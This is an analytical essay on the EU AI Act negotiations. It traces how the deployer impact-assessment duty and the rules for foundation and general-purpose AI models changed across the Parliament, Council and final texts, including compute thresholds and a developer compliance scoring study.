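On 12 July, two days before the ambassadors met, 150 civil society groups asked for more than even Parliament had proposed. Their statement, in Human Rights Watch's *EU Trilogues* (2023), called for all public and private deployers to carry out an assessment before each deployment of a high-risk system. Deployers would have to publish every assessment and meaningfully involve civil society and affected people. The groups argued that AI systems help determine who gets public services, welfare, education and work, so people must be able to understand and challenge these uses. They also wanted people to have the right to complain to a national authority and to get an effective remedy, without which a published assessment would be of limited use to the person harmed.

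Parliament argued that deployers are best placed to judge a system's effects because they see it at work in real conditions. The developer of a recruitment tool, for example, cannot know which jobs an employer will use it for, who will apply, or whether anyone will read the rejected applications. The main weakness of the Presidency's focus on leftover risks is that many risks to rights arise from how an organisation uses a system. That focus works only if the risk lies mostly in the system itself.

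One strong argument for narrowing the requirement was duplication. Many high-risk systems process personal data, so deployers would often have to carry out a data protection assessment that covered some of the same issues. The Council also feared that the burden would discourage companies from using AI in Europe, and critics doubted that many organisations could understand a system's risks well enough to assess them for each right. But that doubt is also a reason against narrowing, because an organisation that cannot work out how a system may affect people's rights has a poor claim to be using it on them.

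The Council had a weaker argument for exempting private companies. According to Wolters Kluwer, it reasoned that they would face similar obligations under the planned directive on corporate due diligence. As adopted in 2024, that directive covered only companies with more than 1,000 employees and a turnover above €450 million, which excluded most private employers, landlords and lenders.

### From July to the adopted Act

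The Council's notes record no agreement on Article 29a at the July trilogue. Its November note confirms that the article was still open. The note's list of articles agreed at the second and third trilogues includes none between 27 and 30, and the impact assessment is listed among the subjects for 6 December.

The governments were apparently not yet committed to the impact assessment either. In November the Presidency was still asking them whether they would accept a "light version", and told them that some form of assessment was "absolutely necessary" for a deal with Parliament. It also said the subject was closely linked to the bans and the exceptions for law enforcement. That link may explain the long wait, since the Council would gain more from conceding on impact assessments if it got a concession on policing in return.

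The duty changed as follows:

| Text | Who must make the assessment | Involving others |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament, June 2023 | All deployers of Annex III systems, except in critical infrastructure | Six weeks for authorities and representatives of affected people to respond |
| Presidency, 10 July 2023 | Public-sector bodies | No consultation, or a voluntary one |
| Presidency, 24 November 2023 | Public bodies and private companies providing services of general interest | Notification of the results to the market surveillance authority |
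| Adopted Act, 2024 | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and deployers of systems for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance | Notification of the results to the market surveillance authority |

*Artificial Intelligence Act*, the European Parliament's press release on the December deal, says that its negotiators "successfully managed" to include a mandatory assessment that also applied to insurance and banking. The claim of success is fair on scope, because the Presidency's July version would have left out every private company. But a private employer that uses AI to sort job applications still does not have to carry out an assessment, although recruitment is one of the Act's standard examples of a high-risk use.

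The Council did better on substance. The adopted Article 27 does not require deployers to consult anyone, to consider the environment, or to refrain from using a system if they find no way to reduce its risks. Public authorities must enter a summary of their findings in the EU database, but banks and insurers need not publish anything. The assessment complements the one required by data protection law, much as the Presidency had wanted.

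The 2026 amendments further reduce the work by letting a deployer refer to the relevant parts of its data protection assessment, or copy them in, instead of writing them again. The AI Office must supply a questionnaire template, including through an automated tool, with room for those references. The Article 27 duty is among those postponed, so deployers do not have to make their first assessments until December 2027.

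## Foundation models: the positions at the start

Foundation models were among the "higher-level issues" that the Presidency left for later in its July note. Parliament and the Council had each written rules for AI that can serve many purposes, but they had different products in mind and placed the obligations on different companies, partly because they wrote them at different times. The member states' ambassadors approved the Council's General Approach on 18 November 2022, according to the note presenting it to ministers, and OpenAI released ChatGPT twelve days later. Parliament settled its article on foundation models the following spring, when ChatGPT dominated public debate about AI.

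### What the Commission's proposal left out

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules on foundation models or general-purpose AI systems. Its rules on high-risk systems depended on a system's intended purpose, meaning the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. Unlike a tool for ranking job applicants, a language model that translates, writes code or ranks applicants as the customer asks has no single intended purpose, so its developer could usually stay outside the high-risk rules.

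The Commission's proposal came closest to addressing foundation models in Article 52 (Article 50 in the adopted Act), on transparency. Providers had to make sure people knew when they were dealing with an AI system, and anyone who used AI to make a deepfake had to disclose it. KEI's *New EU AI legislation*, a post by a non-profit that works on intellectual property, reproduces the text of the article.

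### Parliament's duties for foundation models

Article 3(1c) defined a foundation model as one "trained on broad data at scale", designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. The definition covered the trained model itself, before anyone built a product around it. It set no minimum size or ability, so a modest research model could qualify along with GPT-4. Parliament separately defined "large training runs" as those needing computing resources above "a very high threshold", but gave no number.

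Article 28b (largely replaced by Articles 53 and 55) set out what the provider of a foundation model had to do before releasing it:

- identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and document the risks that remained;
- use only datasets that it had checked for suitable sources and possible bias;
- achieve "appropriate levels" of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility (how readily people can correct the model), safety and cybersecurity, and test for them with independent experts;
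- reduce energy use and waste, once there were standards for doing so, and make it possible to measure the model's consumption;
- write technical documentation and instructions that would let companies building on the model meet their own duties, and keep the documentation for ten years;
- run a quality management system, with some freedom to experiment in how it did so;
- register the model in the EU database.

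These duties applied whether the provider sold the model on its own, built it into a product, offered it as an online service or released it under an open-source licence. Parliament had exempted much other open-source AI from the Act but expressly excluded foundation models from that exemption.

The list is long, but much of it is loosely worded. For example, there was no agreed way to measure whether a large language model was interpretable, so the meaning of "appropriate" would have depended on standards that did not yet exist. Article 28b also left it to the provider to ensure that the model complied, and did not require a notified body to inspect it.

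Paragraph 4 added three duties for generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video. They applied to providers of the underlying models and to companies that specialised someone else's model into a generative system. Both groups had to tell people that they were dealing with AI, as Article 52 already required, and build in safeguards against generating illegal content, while respecting freedom of expression. They also had to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their use of copyrighted training data.

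The copyright duty was the hardest to carry out. KEI supported transparency for authors but pointed out that developers often collect training data from across the internet, which can make it very difficult or impossible to identify the works used. Parliament's wording made this worse by requiring a summary of protected material, which a developer would have to separate from everything else. Copyright in the EU arises without registration, so there is no complete list to check against.

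### The Council's rules for general-purpose AI systems

The Council's text, in Article 3(1b), defined a general-purpose AI system as one that its provider intended to perform "generally applicable functions" such as translation, answering questions or recognising speech. Parliament used the same term for systems that could be adapted to uses for which they had not been specifically designed. The Council's rules also covered pre-trained models sold for customers to refine, so they would normally have applied to large language models.

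Under Article 4b, a general-purpose AI system would have to meet the requirements for high-risk systems if someone might use it as a high-risk system or as part of one. The requirements would apply only after the Commission had adapted them in implementing acts. It would have to do so within 18 months of the Act's entry into force, taking account of technical feasibility and how companies in the supply chain depended on each other. The provider would then assess its own system, register it, attach the CE mark and monitor it after sale. The Council did not ask for a quality management system.

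The Council of the EU gave a technical reason for this method and also a political one, that implementing acts would let the member states "keep the final say" on how the requirements applied. Bitkom (2022), the German digital industry association, objected to leaving such a central question to the EU's administration when the consequences for companies could be so large. The objection has some force, because a developer reading the Council's text could tell that it would have duties but not what they would require. On the other hand, a law written in November 2022 would have described technology that changed a great deal in the following months.

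Under Article 4c, Article 4b did not apply if the provider explicitly ruled out all high-risk uses in its instructions. The provider had to do this in good faith, and the exclusion did not count if the provider had sufficient reason to think that people might misuse the system. A provider that learned of misuse had to take measures to stop it.

### One language model under each text

Suppose a developer sells a language model to a small firm, which uses it to build a tool that ranks job applicants. Recruitment is one of the uses listed in Annex III, so the firm is the provider of a high-risk AI system. All three institutions' texts require the firm to put the tool through a conformity assessment, but they differ on the developer's obligations.

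Under the Commission's proposal, the developer of a foundation model has almost no obligations. The firm that builds a system on the model has to explain and document that system, even though it did not make the most important component and may not be able to inspect it.

Under the Council's text, the developer has no special duties until the implementing acts apply. After that, its model must meet the adapted high-risk requirements, because a customer might use it for recruitment. The developer must also give the firm the information it needs to comply. But the developer can avoid all these duties by validly excluding high-risk uses. This also ends the duty to help the firm, which is part of Article 4b. The firm then has to find another model or use this one against its instructions.

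Under Parliament's text, the developer must comply with Article 28b before it sells the model to anyone, and it cannot avoid this duty by excluding recruitment as a use. Once the firm integrates the model directly into its tool, Article 28 (25) requires the developer to supply documentation, technical access or other help. The two companies must put the details in a written contract. Because the firm is small, Article 28a also protects it from unfair terms imposed by the developer, such as a clause that lets the developer alone decide whether its documentation is adequate. The Council wanted to delete Article 28a.

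In a note of 28 November 2023, the Council of the EU described the two approaches as focusing on different parts of the supply chain while sharing the same concerns. This is accurate but understates how hard the choice was. Parliament's text gave the recruitment firm much better protection, but it would have put the same duties on a developer whose customers only wrote advertising copy. The Council's text tied duties to possible high-risk use, but whether most of them applied depended on the developer's own instructions.

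### June and July 2023

The record does not confirm Agence Europe's prediction that the first discussions would focus on foundation models. In its October and November accounts of the 18 July meeting, the Council of the EU does not say whether the negotiators discussed foundation models. The earliest talks on the subject recorded in the Council's notes took place at the fourth trilogue, on 24 October.

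Mangin reported that the early application Benifei wanted to press for in July might cover only certain types of system, such as generative AI. Benifei also wanted a quick start for two voluntary schemes, the AI Pact and a code of conduct on AI, but warned that they must not have a "problematic impact" on the legislation. The schemes could fill the gap before the law applied, but he may have worried that companies could use them to argue that binding rules were unnecessary.

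### What companies and campaigners wanted

The best-known criticism of Parliament's text was an open letter from executives of 150 businesses, including Siemens and Heineken. The Financial Times reported on the letter, and the Future of Life Institute's newsletter summarised that report. The executives argued that the rules would endanger Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty by imposing disproportionate compliance costs and liability risks. They wanted the law to state broad principles within a risk-based approach, and a body of industry experts to monitor how it was applied as the technology advanced.

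Tudorache replied that the executives had not read the text and were reacting to a few aggressive lobbyists. This was too dismissive, because Article 28b covered every foundation model, while the rest of the Act imposed duties according to how risky a use was. He had a better case against the executives' demand for broad principles, since Article 28b was already general and left much of the detail to standards, which industry helps to write.

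The German AI Association made a narrower proposal. It accepted transparency and data governance duties for foundation models but wanted them to be proportionate to the risk of the specific use. This was close to the Council's approach, and both have the difficulty that a developer often does not know what its customers will do with the model.

The Future of Life Institute wanted stricter rules than Parliament did. It supported placing most of the responsibility on the companies that build general-purpose systems, because they have the money and knowledge to comply. It also asked for outside conformity assessments and for "know-your-customer" checks, which require developers to find out who is using their models. It argued that large companies should not be able to escape their responsibilities by declaring that their systems must not be used for high-risk purposes, though Article 4c allowed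 something very close to this.

### Could developers have complied?

Researchers at Stanford University assessed how close developers already were to meeting Parliament's draft. They found 22 requirements for providers of foundation models in the text and kept the 12 that they could judge from public information. These covered subjects such as data sources, copyright, energy use, risks, testing and documentation for other companies. The researchers scored ten providers from 0 to 4 on each requirement, for a maximum of 48 points.

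| Provider and model | Score out of 48 |
|---|---|
| BigScience, BLOOM | 36 |
| EleutherAI, GPT-NeoX | 29 |
| Google, PaLM 2 | 27 |
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | 25 |
| Cohere, Command | 23 |
| Stability AI, Stable Diffusion 2 | 22 |
| Meta, LLaMA | 21 |
| AI21 Labs, Jurassic-2 | 8 |
| Anthropic, Claude | 7 |
| Aleph Alpha, Luminous | 5 |

The providers did particularly badly on copyright because few gave any information about the status of their training data. Providers that released their models openly tended to disclose more about data and computing power.

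The scores measure openness better than compliance. Article 28b required providers to prepare documentation for authorities and customers, but it required them to publish much less. A company that tested its model thoroughly and kept the results private could have complied and still scored badly. The study does weaken the claim, which KEI attributed to some industry representatives, that the transparency requirements were "technically infeasible". BLOOM met most of the requirements the researchers tested. But it came from an open research collaboration, which had less reason than a company to keep its methods secret.

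### From tiers to the adopted rules

The Presidency's proposed compromise, set out in a Council of the EU note of 17 October, dropped the single set of duties for all models. Every provider of a foundation model would have to document and evaluate it, give information to the companies building on it and let them test it. "Very capable" models would also need a risk management system, regular checks by independent auditors, and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model fail. Outside testers vetted by a new AI Office would do the red-teaming. General-purpose AI systems with very large numbers of users would also need red-teaming and risk management.

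The Presidency suggested identifying very capable models by the amount of computation used to train them, with the threshold set at the level expected of the best models of 2024 and 2025. It acknowledged that training computation was only a proxy for what a model can do. A provider above the threshold could therefore argue that its model did not belong in the group, and the AI Office could add models below it.

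The fourth trilogue ended without agreement on foundation models. In November, according to press reports, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the models themselves. In a joint paper, they argued that the Act should regulate the uses of AI, and proposed "mandatory self-regulation" of foundation models through codes of conduct, at first without penalties. The reports linked the three countries' position to concern for European developers, especially Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany.

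On 28 November the Presidency presented a proposal merging the two mandates, with rules now applying to "general-purpose AI models". A model would count as posing a systemic risk if it had exceptional capabilities or a very wide reach. The law would presume exceptional capabilities if training had taken more than 10^26 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic calculations), and a very wide reach if the model had at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The proposal dropped the vetted outside testers and independent auditors from October. Providers could instead demonstrate compliance by following a Commission-approved code of practice. This partly met the three governments' position, but the codes would implement legal duties, which the three had opposed.

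The merged proposal drew on both original texts. It would write duties for models into the law, as Parliament preferred. General-purpose systems that deployers could use directly for a high-risk purpose would have to meet requirements adapted through implementing acts, as the Council had wanted. The copyright summary became easier to produce because it now covered training content in general, so developers no longer had to identify the protected works. A December draft, *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), exempted openly released models from most of the duties, but not from those on systemic risk.

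The adopted Act lowered the threshold to 10^25 operations. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10^25, so the November threshold would probably have excluded every model then on the market. Providers of all general-purpose models must prepare technical documentation, inform companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, with some exemptions for open-source models. Providers of models above the threshold must also evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack. The Act left out Parliament's requirements to register every model and run a quality management system.

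These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, a year before the date originally set for most of the Act, so Benifei got close to the early start he had asked for. According to Your AI Reference, the 2026 amendments left the core duties unchanged, and the penalties for these providers were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Models already on sale in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

A developer that sells a new language model to the recruitment firm must therefore already give the firm documentation on the model's abilities and limits. The firm's own duties do not start until December 2027.
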